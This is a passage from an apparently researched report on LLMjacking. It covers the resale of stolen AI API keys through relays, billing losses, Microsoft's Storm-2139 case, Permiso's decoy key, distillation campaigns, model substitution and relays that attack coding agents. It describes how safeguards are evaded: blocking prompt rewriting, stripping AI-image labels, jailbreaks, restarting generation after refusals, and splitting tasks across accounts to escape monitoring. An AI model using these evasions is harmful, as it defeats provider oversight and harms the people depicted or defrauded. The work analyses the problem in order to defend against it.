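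People who buy an unlimited plan tend to use more than that. If 4,000 customers each used $250 worth in a month, they would consume $1 million and pay $240,000. An honest reseller would lose $760,000, but a thief would keep the $240,000, less his running costs, and his victims would lose about four times what he took in. Heavier use widens this gap because it raises the victims' costs while each customer still pays the thief the same amount.

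An honest reseller has to charge at least what he pays for tokens, but a thief only has to cover the cost of obtaining keys and running the gateway, so competition can push his price far lower. This explains why the discounts can be so large and vary so much. Jet Night's price is 40% to 76% below the legitimate plans Duggan compares it with. Kirk reports discounts of 70% to 90% on standard subscriptions, and the marketplace behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar offered 40% to 60%.

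He does have to keep replacing the keys. If each one lasted 30 hours under heavy use, as in the Wiz case, he would need 24 a month for a single continuous stream of requests. The October break-ins could have supplied many at once, because each platform stored keys for many customers. Unit 42 thinks the credentials stolen in recent attacks on npm packages could supply transfer stations for years. That seems to overestimate how long the supply would last, since GitHub's mass revocation after the Nx attack left only about 5% of the tokens Wiz examined still valid.

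Capacity limits the reseller more than cost does. He pays nothing for tokens, but each stolen account can handle only a limited number of requests a minute, and customers will leave if their requests fail. A key with broad permissions is therefore worth more to him. The key in the Wiz case allowed calls through all of Amazon's regions, which spread the load so widely that rate limits stopped only about 6% of calls. A company can reduce a key's value to resellers by letting it call models only in the regions the company uses.

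The customers are often ordinary programmers looking for a lower price, but others cannot buy access legally. In 2024, Sysdig found a student at a Russian university using a model through stolen AWS credentials for a final project about a chatbot. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Changes to providers' prices or free allowances would not move a buyer like this to a legitimate account, because no provider would sell him one.

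### From estimated losses to real bills

The first loss figures were calculated rather than taken from victims' bills. In May 2024, Sysdig put the worst case at more than $46,000 a day. In September 2024, it raised the figure to more than $100,000 a day because a newer model, Claude 3 Opus, cost two to three times as much.

Sysdig observed far less activity, counting about 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. At 2.8 cents each, the price of a medium-length question to Claude 2, the requests in those three hours would have cost about $1,700.

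By 2026, there were real charges to compare with these estimates:

| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Over $46,000 a day | Sysdig's calculated maximum for Claude 2 |
| September 2024 | Over $100,000 a day | Sysdig's calculated maximum for Claude 3 Opus |
| Early 2026 | $82,314 in two days | A bill to a small software firm in Mexico |
| March 2026 | About $600,000 in three weeks | The list price of credits that the victim had received free |
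| April 2026 | $25,000 | A bill to a software architect |
| August 2026 | Nearly $1 million | Charges in a case that Unit 42 reported |
| November 2026 | Over $100,000 in a day, up to $1 million in total | Charges in the cases that Google reported |

The Mexican firm's bill averages about $41,000 a day, close to Sysdig's first estimate, and the worst days in Google's cases match the second. Sysdig's calculations were therefore a reasonable guide to how bad a theft could get, though they don't measure a typical loss.

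The three reports of a near-million-dollar loss may also overlap, and describe only one or two thefts. In August 2026, Unit 42 reported nearly $1 million in charges "before discovery and containment". In September, Kirk described an unnamed organisation that owed almost $1 million before the fraud was "discovered and contained", which is probably the same case. Google's November report doesn't name its victim either.

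The victim in the $600,000 case was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which published its own account (METR, 2026). One of its researchers ran agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built with AI, silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key.

METR took three weeks to notice the theft. Its experiments normally use huge numbers of tokens, so its staff were used to seeing odd errors and usage limits. The model's developer had also given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and no budget ran out. At the time, METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key. The stolen usage averaged about $29,000 a day at list price.

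### Who bears the loss

A customer whose key is stolen usually owes the full bill, because the provider's terms make the account holder responsible for use of the account. Unit 42 writes that victims have "very little recourse" to recover the money and that the cost could bankrupt a small business.

The Mexican firm feared exactly that. It had three developers and normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models. The thief's two days of use cost 457 times as much, according to Tom's Hardware. One developer complained that Google had no basic safeguards against a jump that extreme, such as freezing the service until someone had reviewed it. Google's support staff refused to reduce the bill. They cited the company's shared responsibility model, under which customers must secure their own credentials and pay for any unauthorised use, according to Briefly's summary of an article in The Register.

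One refusal does not show how often providers give refunds. Customers whose provider quietly cancels the bill have less reason to complain in public, so the known cases probably overrepresent refusals. This refusal came from the support desk, and a company may settle a dispute later without announcing it.

One argument for making customers pay is that they choose where to store their keys, and they would have less reason to be careful if providers always covered the cost. Some might also falsely blame a thief for their own charges. The provider would struggle to disprove this, since its records show the customer's valid key either way.

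But providers are better placed to stop a theft in progress. They can see an account's spending jump from $180 a month to tens of thousands of dollars a day and compare it with attacks on other customers. A provider that charges the victim in full also earns revenue from the theft. If it cancels the bill, it loses only what the computing cost to supply, which should be less than the list price. If providers had to absorb losses above some multiple of a customer's normal spending, customers would still be responsible for ordinary carelessness, but providers would have a reason to act on extreme jumps.

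Okta reports that some providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards from the account. This limits further charges but does not refund those the thief has already run up. In METR's case, the model's developer bore the loss, as it had supplied the computing for free.

### Who publishes the figures

Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against the thefts they describe. Sysdig sells cloud security. Unit 42's report recommends several of its parent company's products and gives telephone numbers for its response team. Google owns Mandiant, which companies can hire after a break-in, and also sells the cloud accounts and models that thieves abuse. All of these companies benefit when readers remember the largest cases, because a possible loss of $1 million is a better reason to buy a security product than a loss of a few hundred dollars.

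This affects which figures they choose to publish, though it doesn't make the figures false. Their investigators also see an unusual group of victims, because a company is unlikely to hire Mandiant over a small bill. Google doesn't give the number of incidents or the total loss. Duggan, whose own company sells security data, points out that Google's figures therefore describe large cases selected for the report and can't be used as averages.

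Smaller losses receive less attention. Read and McCarthy mention customers of one hacked developer platform who were left with bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars. These reports come from social media posts, so they are no better a guide to the average loss, but they suggest how widely losses vary.

The numbers can also grow as others repeat them. Google wrote of more than $100,000 in a single day, while TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* said businesses could run up such bills "in minutes". Google used the phrase "minutes or hours" to describe how soon charges mounted after intruders switched on a model service, so TechRadar may have combined the two statements. Okta lists METR's $600,000 among examples of theft increasing token bills, even though METR received no bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000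 in AI Credits* has a dramatic headline but explains that the sum is the credits' commercial value.

The same companies predict that the thefts will keep growing. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, and Sysdig calls it "the new cryptomining". The resale arithmetic makes growth plausible, but a forecast needs a count of victims over time, which a few large bills cannot provide. The AI and cloud providers are in the best position to supply that count because they issue the bills and receive the refund requests. They could publish the number of disputed charges each year and the median amount without naming customers.

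## Banned content made on stolen accounts

A company whose key is stolen usually learns what the thief's requests cost, but not what they contained. In a few cases from 2024, investigators saw the content, and much of it was sexual. Microsoft traced thousands of banned images to keys stolen from its customers and sued the people it held responsible. The security company Permiso left one of its own keys in public and recorded what strangers did with it.

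### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make content its rules prohibit. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the thieves had taken keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and Microsoft did not know exactly how they had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a public statement on the case, attributes the abuse to a group the company calls Storm-2139 and says its members collected credentials that customers had exposed in public. Both accounts can be true if public sources supplied only some of the keys.

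The group's program let users request an image by describing it in a simple form, without writing any code. A relay then passed the description to Azure using a stolen key. When the image was ready, the relay saved a copy on a server in Virginia, recorded the prompt and sent the image back to the user.

Azure rewrites image prompts by default to make them safer, and the group's software tried to prevent this. The software also showed users when the content filter had rejected a prompt. Microsoft argues that these features helped the group work out how to get around its safeguards. The software could also remove the label Azure attaches to each image to identify it as AI-generated. Without the label, the person shown in a fake intimate image loses an easy way to prove it is fake.

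Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted and supplied them, and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. In February 2025, the company named four defendants:

| Defendant | Apparent location | What Microsoft alleges they had |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Iran | The image program's website and code, and stolen Azure keys |
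| Ricky Yuen | Hong Kong | A version of the relay for Google's cloud, and what appear to be stolen Google keys |
| Alan Krysiak | United Kingdom | A version of the relay for Azure and other companies' models, and stolen credentials |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Vietnam | The same kind of relay and credentials as Krysiak |

These are one side's allegations in a civil suit. If they are correct, Microsoft could not have ended the operation by securing its own service, because the relay also worked with other providers' models.

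The seven remaining defendants are users Microsoft had not identified by name. Microsoft alleges that four of them made misogynist content, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access unlawfully but do not seem to have made anything that broke the terms of use.

Microsoft filed the case on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), and a judge allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. The company made the case public in January 2025, when Masada's *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* described tools built to bypass the safeguards of several AI services. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft could at that point identify the ten original defendants only by the websites and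 tools they used.

The publicity helped the investigation. Members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that a relay had more than 3,500 users and that its operators might have stolen millions from Azure. The sender may have wanted to get a rival into trouble, so the figures are weak evidence. Microsoft gives no total for the stolen usage, and its computer-fraud claim required it to show a loss of only $5,000.

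Microsoft dropped its claims against a suspected developer in Illinois, without giving up the right to sue again, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. In February 2025 it said it was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and elsewhere. *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, reports seized domains for Storm-2139 but no arrest or judgment. It also includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two unrelated cases, so Microsoft would probably have listed an arrest or judgment here too, unless the proceedings were secret.

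According to the list, the seizure also cut off the group's income. This is hard to verify because, although a court order can take down a website, people in different countries held their own copies of the relay.

### Permiso's exposed key

Permiso first saw an intruder use a client's AWS account to run AI models in February 2024. More cases followed, usually after a client had exposed a key on GitHub. None of the clients had turned on logging of prompts and answers, so Permiso could see that somebody had used the models but not what they had used them for.

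Permiso set up a decoy account with logging switched on and put its key on GitHub on 25 June 2024. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that strangers tried to use the key within minutes. AWS spotted the exposed key the same day and advised Permiso to act, but the researchers left it live.

Over the next six weeks, people on 12 networks tried to use the account's models. Traffic did not rise sharply until 5 August, when one of them began sending thousands of requests. AWS blocked the account's access to the models about 35 hours after the surge began and 42 days after the first misuse. Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests in two days. Krebs on Security (2024) puts the bill at $3,500 and says the whole experiment lasted two days, but that period covers only the surge.

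Nearly all of the requests came from a single address in Moldova. Whoever controlled it ran a chat service where customers role-played with invented characters, and the service used jailbreaks to get past the model's refusals. Almost all of the role-play was sexual, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children. Permiso doesn't give a figure for that share, but even 1% would be 750 requests. Ian Ahl, Permiso's head of threat research, told Krebs on Security that much of the rest was harmless sexual role-play, though some depicted rape.

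AWS objected that the researchers had "deliberately disregarded security best practices" and had chosen not to act on its warning. This is a fair criticism of any comparison with a real theft, since a careful customer would have revoked the key on the first day. But the automatic restrictions that AWS placed on the exposed key on 1 August did not then cover its AI service, and the surge began four days later. AWS closed this gap shortly before the findings were published in October.

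The researchers never established which chat service had used the key. They suspected one website because it offered almost every character they searched for by name. The site's operator replied that the site ran its own models and that anyone could connect such characters to another company's model using their own key. This explanation is plausible, and the matching names don't prove that the site used the stolen key, because users share characters widely.

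### What else people ask for

Sysdig found a similar pattern in other AWS accounts in 2024. About 95% of the prompts it examined were role-play, mostly adult. Sysdig then narrowed its analysis to about 4,800 prompts, of which 80% were in English and 10% in Korean. The rest were in languages including Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese.

Some of the other requests were harmless, such as one for help with the last step of a puzzle. Others were for the model to read the text in images, most of which were adult. One intruder had a model write a program that would generate stories continuously and start again whenever the model refused.

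The 95% figure does not measure rule-breaking. The puzzle request, for example, came with instructions telling the model to play a character, so a count based on format might well classify it as role-play. The figure also counts requests rather than people. A chat service sends a new request for every line of dialogue, while someone who wants a phishing email may need only one, so a few busy services could send more requests than a much larger number of other users.

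The way researchers collect prompts also distorts the picture. Permiso found that some resellers' software checks whether an account stores prompts and avoids the account if it does. "Enabling logging is actually a deterrent to these attackers," Ahl said, which gives defenders a good reason to turn it on. But Permiso's and Sysdig's records come from intruders who did not check for logging or did not care about it, so the people with the most to hide may be missing from the sample.

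Both samples are also more than two years old, and the newer evidence is less direct. The OllamaDrama decoys received few harmful requests in the summer of 2026, but they had no model that could hold a conversation, so they were unlikely to attract a role-play service.

Many of the resellers' customers are programmers, so coding probably makes up a larger share of hijacked use now than it did in 2024, when far fewer people had coding agents. Only the providers and the relays have the prompts that could confirm this.

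### How request laundering works

Suppose a man wants a fake intimate image of an actress. If he requests it through his own Azure account, the filter may block him, and he may lose the account if he keeps trying. So he subscribes instead to a relay that holds a key stolen from an engineering firm.

The relay sends his request with the firm's key, so Azure treats it as the firm's. The content filter checks for hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of what it finds as safe, low, medium or high. Customers can adjust how strict the filter is, but only those Microsoft has approved can control it fully. The firm's settings apply to the man's request. If the firm has loosened them for a legitimate reason, he benefits. If it uses the defaults, the stolen key doesn't help him get the image past the filter, which may be why Storm-2139's software had features aimed at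 the filter itself.

Azure then stores the prompt and the result for up to 30 days, in records kept separately for the firm. Automated classifiers scan for harmful content, and a second system measures how often it appears in that customer's requests and how severe it is. Because this monitoring covers each customer separately, it may miss a relay that uses many customers' keys, unless Microsoft also compares activity across customers.

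If the system flags the request, an authorised Microsoft employee may read it. The employee can recognise the forbidden content, but the request is recorded under the firm's name. Once Microsoft has confirmed a pattern of abuse, it emails the firm, which usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend the firm's access if the abuse is severe or continues.

The laundering often fails at this point. The firm can replace the key and tell Microsoft that it never makes images, and Microsoft can start looking for a thief. But the man has lost nothing, and his relay can switch to another customer's key. Microsoft can still see the request, but laundering gives him time and protects him from the penalty.

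Making prohibited content can expose a theft. Microsoft discovered Storm-2139's use of the stolen keys through the prohibited material the group was making. Content monitoring would not have flagged someone who used the same keys to write ordinary software.

Microsoft deletes the stored text after 30 days, however. If the 42 days of misuse in Permiso's experiment had taken place on Azure, the prompts from the first 12 days would have been gone by the time of the block. Microsoft also lets some customers switch off abuse monitoring, for example because they handle confidential or legally regulated data, and then stores none of their prompts. These customers need to guard their keys especially well, because an investigator would have no text to show that a stranger had sent the requests.

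On AWS, an intruder could also rely on the victim's stated reason for using AI. In 2024, customers had to submit a form with their company name, website and intended use to get access to certain models. AWS applied the same form to later requests for other models, so an intruder could use the one that the victim had filled in honestly. If there was no form, the intruder submitted one. The intruder that Permiso described often entered a Brazilian web address. A victim that retrieves the form after a theft may therefore find that the intruder wrote it.

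The two services left different records and gave different people access to them:

| | Azure OpenAI, as Microsoft described it in 2025 | AWS, in the 2024 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Whose settings applied | The victim's content filter | The victim's permissions and approved models |
| Whether prompts were stored | Yes, for up to 30 days, unless the customer had an exemption | Only if the victim had switched the log on |
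| Who could read them | Microsoft employees, once the system had flagged them | The victim |
| Who received the warning | The victim | The victim |
| Whose access was at risk | The victim's | The victim's |

If the requests involved child abuse, a victim that stored no prompts can point to unfamiliar network addresses and unusual times of day, but it cannot tell the police what the intruder asked for or prove that its own staff asked for nothing similar. Prompt logging provides better evidence, but it also leaves the abusive text on the victim's systems, and the victim needs legal advice on how to preserve and report it.

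In the Storm-2139 case, the relay kept its own records, including users' prompts and copies of their images. Its operators could therefore have known more than Microsoft did about who was asking for what.

### Breaking rules or saving money

A stolen key does not change what a model will write. The chat service in Permiso's experiment still needed jailbreaks, just as it would have with an account it paid for. This weakens the idea that people hijack models mainly to get banned content, although Microsoft presents Storm-2139 as a scheme to defeat safety measures, and most of the prompts that Permiso and Sysdig recorded also seem to fit that idea.

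Using the key saved the service money, and Ahl thinks that was the reason for using it. The operators "don't want to pay for all the prompting that their subscribers are doing," he told Krebs on Security. The 75,000 requests cost $3,500, or a little under five cents each. The site that Permiso suspected, which denies involvement, charged as little as $5 a month. At that rate per request, $5 would pay for about 110 messages, which a keen user could send in an evening. A service that charged so little could hardly have afforded to pay for its own use of this model, even if the provider had allowed everything its customers wrote.

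The provider would not have allowed this content, so the service would have needed a supply of new accounts and a way to pay for them. Stolen keys solved both problems.

Three of the seven Storm-2139 users apparently broke no content rules, which is further evidence that some people only want access. The sample is tiny, and Microsoft picked the defendants. But Microsoft found the scheme because of its forbidden images, which should have made rule-breakers more likely to appear in the case. An investigation that began with an unexplained bill might have found a larger share of people doing ordinary work.

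Some buyers use stolen accounts because they can't get their own. Sysdig reported that sellers supplied people banned by AI services and customers in sanctioned countries. The records don't show how many buyers belonged to either group. The Russian student with the chatbot project asked for nothing harmful. A banned user may want to repeat whatever led to the ban, or may just want to keep using the model for work.

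The operator of a relay doesn't need to share any of these motives. He can sell the same subscription to a programmer who wants a discount and to someone who wants abusive images, and send both customers' requests through the same stolen key. The evidence from 2024 shows that sexual role-play accounted for most of the hijacked requests that researchers could read, but it doesn't show that people stole the access for that purpose. They probably did so mainly to save or make money.

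The distinction affects which remedies are likely to work. Cheaper official access would draw away some programmers, but it would do little about customers whose requests the provider forbids. Stricter enforcement against forbidden content would make a relay less useful to those customers, but it could also lead more banned users to look for one. Faster detection of stolen keys would affect both groups, because both depend on those keys.

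People who want only sexual or violent text can also get it without theft, by running an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses. A stolen account is worth the trouble to them mainly if the commercial model writes better or if they lack the hardware to run their own. For more dangerous work, such as hacking, the gap in ability between leading and open models matters more.

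## Relay services and the loss of the real user's identity

Storm-2139's relays served people who wanted images that Microsoft forbids. Other relays have had much larger customers, including AI companies that wanted to train on Claude's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer.

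### The February campaigns

The accusation concerned distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objected because the three companies had done it secretly and without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies reached it through relays.

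One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the collection of training data with other customers' requests. Such networks spread their accounts across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and they replace accounts that Anthropic bans. Over the three campaigns, the accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. A coding agent that sends a request every ten seconds would reach that number in about two hours.

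| Company | Exchanges | What it collected | How Anthropic linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
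| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Request metadata, signs in the infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

A shared payment method suggests that the same people ran several accounts, but those people could have been the relay's operators. Metadata that leads to named employees is much stronger evidence of who wanted the answers. But Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the matches. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China.

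None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused them of breaking "corporate law", but the statement it quoted mentions only terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune also brought up Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is relevant to whether Anthropic is in a good position to complain but not to whether the campaigns took place.

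US agencies have since made similar accusations against six companies in an advisory of 8 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. The article adds that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has shown how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on the practice.

### Accounts that look like ordinary customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, including the original three. Alibaba's was the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The relays opened accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. They also used API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so a firm that leaks a key may end up supplying a competitor's training data.

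Anthropic gives both accounts and exchanges for four of these operations, which makes it possible to work out how busy a typical account was:

| Operation in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
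| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A limit on each account's daily use might have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu, though it would also have restricted honest firms that run coding agents. It would not have affected Moonshot, whose accounts each sent about as many requests as an occasional user. These judgments rest on per-account averages, and an account may also have carried other traffic that Anthropic did not count.

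Moonshot's requests came from its own customers, who thought they were using the company's Kimi model. Moonshot sent their prompts to Claude without telling them, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek did the same to selected customers.

Banning accounts had little lasting effect. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who correctly traced one of those accounts to Alibaba could have blamed Alibaba for another company's requests.

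### Twenty requests through twenty accounts

For each request, a relay picks an account from its pool, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. The provider sees that account but not the customer.

Suppose a man setting up a fake investment firm needs twenty pieces of text, including a company history, biographies of invented managers, a page of glowing reviews and a letter explaining why withdrawals take 60 days. Honest firms ask for most of these too. If he requested them all through his own account, a reviewer could see that a language model had made up the firm's managers, customer reviews and reasons for delaying withdrawals in one afternoon. The account would also lead to him, or at least to his payment card.

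A fraudster might subscribe to a relay with 20 accounts that each carry 50 requests a day. If he sends 20 requests in a day and the relay happens to send each through a different account, every account will contain one piece of the fraud and 49 requests about tax returns, Python errors and wedding speeches. Nobody reviewing a single account would see the pattern.

If the provider notices that the 20 accounts share a payment method, it can examine them as a group, but it then has 1,000 requests from an unknown number of people. A search for the invented firm's name might find the man's 20 requests. The provider would then know what somebody was planning but not who, because the accounts lead only to the relay's operator. The operator could say which customer it was, but might have only a throwaway email address and a cryptocurrency payment on record.

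The real user is harder to trace when relays buy access from other relays. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) cites a market study's example of a request that passes through a reseller, a wholesaler and a legitimate routing service before it reaches the company that runs the model. Each business knows only the ones directly before and after it, so an investigator would need records from all of them, possibly in several countries.

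Providers lose less information when the work takes place in one long conversation. The customer's software normally resends the earlier messages with each request, so a provider can read the whole history in the latest one, even if the relay changed accounts partway through.

Large operations are also easier to attribute. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax sent millions of requests, and Anthropic could find patterns in them even though relays had spread the requests across thousands of accounts. Someone who needs only twenty answers leaves much less evidence. Relays therefore probably hide individuals better than they hide large companies, although the companies have attracted most of the attention.

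### Why reading each request is not enough

In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt from the February campaigns, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might want. The request became suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

A case from April 2026 involved much more direct harm. A Chinese studio used accounts from relays to run more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic found that the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Nothing in an individual exchange showed that the dating app user thought the character was human or was paying to talk to it.

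In a tactic called decomposition, someone splits a task that a model would refuse into parts that seem harmless. A filter that judges each request separately has little chance of catching this, so the usual remedy is to examine a user's requests together. But providers normally group requests by account. A relay that divides one person's work among many accounts splits up the history the provider would need to examine, and mixes it with other people's requests.

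Some of the prompts that Moonshot forwarded contained clues to who had written them. One user, who thought he was using Kimi, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. Anthropic concluded from the prompt that he was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Another prompt contained live passwords from several Chinese companies. The relay hid these users behind false accounts but exposed their work to Anthropic, a foreign company to which they had not chosen to send anything.

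### Customers who get a different model

A relay's customer can't easily check which model is answering. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated resellers that researchers had used in published work. They call these resellers shadow APIs, which they define as services that sell access to leading models under their own credentials, bypass the providers' regional restrictions and don't document their source of supply.

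Among papers accepted in 2024 at two large AI conferences, the team found 92 projects whose public code called a language model's API, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' addresses and identified 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing.

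The researchers tested 24 endpoints across three popular services, each endpoint offering a named model. They used fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprinting test, and three more differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

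A fingerprint that matches a cheaper model is good evidence of substitution but not proof, because the method gives only probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do not extend the result to the 14 services they didn't test, but it casts doubt on research that relied on the three they did. A paper that used one of these services to report how easily a named model produces dangerous answers may have measured a different model. On safety tests, the resellers' answers ranged from slightly less harmful than the official model's to nearly twice as harmful by the team's measure.

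Newer tests suggest the problem is common but not universal. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked the relays knowledge questions that the official models could answer and cheaper ones usually couldn't. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.

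That gap is suggestive, but in samples this small it could be chance (p = 0.07). In a repeat test of 35 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, seven verdicts changed, so a relay that passes one week may fail the next. The sample also excluded relays that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English website, and these may include some of the worst.

Some relays' billing was also hard to trust. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five, and it had charged for the extra tokens at its advertised rate. The relay may have added hidden text to the prompts or inflated the count, and a customer who checks only the price per token would notice neither.

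### Relays that attack their customers

A relay can do worse than cheat the customer by substituting a cheaper model, because it can read and change everything that passes through it. Encryption protects each connection, but the relay has to decrypt the request before forwarding it. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones to find out how many abuse this access.

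According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent in a sealed test environment. They ran every command the relays returned while recording changes to files and connections to outside computers. They also sent decoy credentials through the relays and watched for anyone using them.

| What the relay did | Paid relays, out of 28 | Free relays, out of 400 |
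|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into the agent's commands | 1 | 8 |
| Used a decoy AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a decoy cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Two of the free relays hid their attacks. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that had permission prompts turned off and were working on projects in certain programming languages. A customer who tested a relay with a few questions would not detect either attack, and the study may have missed relays with other triggers.

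Wu and colleagues found no inserted code in the 3,332 responses they screened, which is compatible with these results. If one paid relay in 28 attacks its customers, a sample of 20 relays would contain no attackers about half the time. Wu and colleagues also sent single questions rather than running working sessions with an agent, so their requests might not have triggered an attack.

The decoy AWS credentials matter for the wider trade in stolen access. A programmer's agent may read a file that contains her firm's cloud key, which then passes through the relay. The study does not report what the 17 relays did with the credentials. If a stolen key gave access to models, a relay could add it to its pool, and the customer's employer would pay for other customers' requests.

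Liu and colleagues also deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in online groups where relay operators meet. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens and to run at least seven sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not always tell from the provider's logs whether a relay operator, an unrelated thief or somebody further along a chain of relays had used the key, and most victims of key theft would know even less.

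In another experiment, the team set up poorly protected relays as decoys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, other operators built these decoys into their own services, and about two billion tokens passed through them. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the user had allowed the agent to run commands without asking, so a hostile relay operator could have run almost anything on those machines. The users had signed up with a different relay and had no way of knowing that their traffic passed through the decoys.

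Anthropic reports that relay operators often save conversations without the users' knowledge and sell them to AI developers. SenseTime, a Chinese developer, bought such transcripts for distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect training data from paying customers.

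Liu and colleagues recommend that providers sign their models' responses so customers can check that commands are genuine. No major provider was signing agents' commands when Liu and colleagues wrote. Other researchers have designed relays that run in sealed hardware so the operator cannot read the traffic. Signed responses would not stop a relay from copying a password out of the customer's request, and neither measure would identify the customer to the provider.

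### Checking who the customer is

Providers can try to identify the real user by verifying customers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups after finding that relays often exploited them. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail the check.

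If every account required a different verified person, a relay would need thousands of people or convincing forgeries. If each verified account cost $10, replacing the 24,000 accounts from the February campaigns would cost $240,000, or about 1.5 cents per exchange. A company developing a commercial model could probably afford this. A small reseller that earns $5 to $15 from each account's free credit, as Poison Claude may have done, would lose most or all of its profit.

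Verification would also make bans more effective. At present a banned user can open another account under a new name. A provider that had checked his passport could recognise him when he returned, unless he paid someone else to pass the check and hand over the account.

Stolen accounts are a more serious weakness of identity checks. The owner passes the check when she opens the account, and if a thief later copies her API key, his requests are recorded under her verified name. The check makes this record more convincing even though it names the wrong person, so she may find it harder to persuade an investigator that somebody else wrote the prompts. Verified accounts would also be worth more to thieves, since new ones would be harder to open.

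Repeating the identity check when an account looks suspicious would catch some thieves, because someone who has stolen a password usually can't produce the owner's face. If the thief has stolen an API key instead, the check goes to the real owner, who passes easily, and the thief can keep using the key until she replaces it. The check can still warn her if it tells her what looked wrong.

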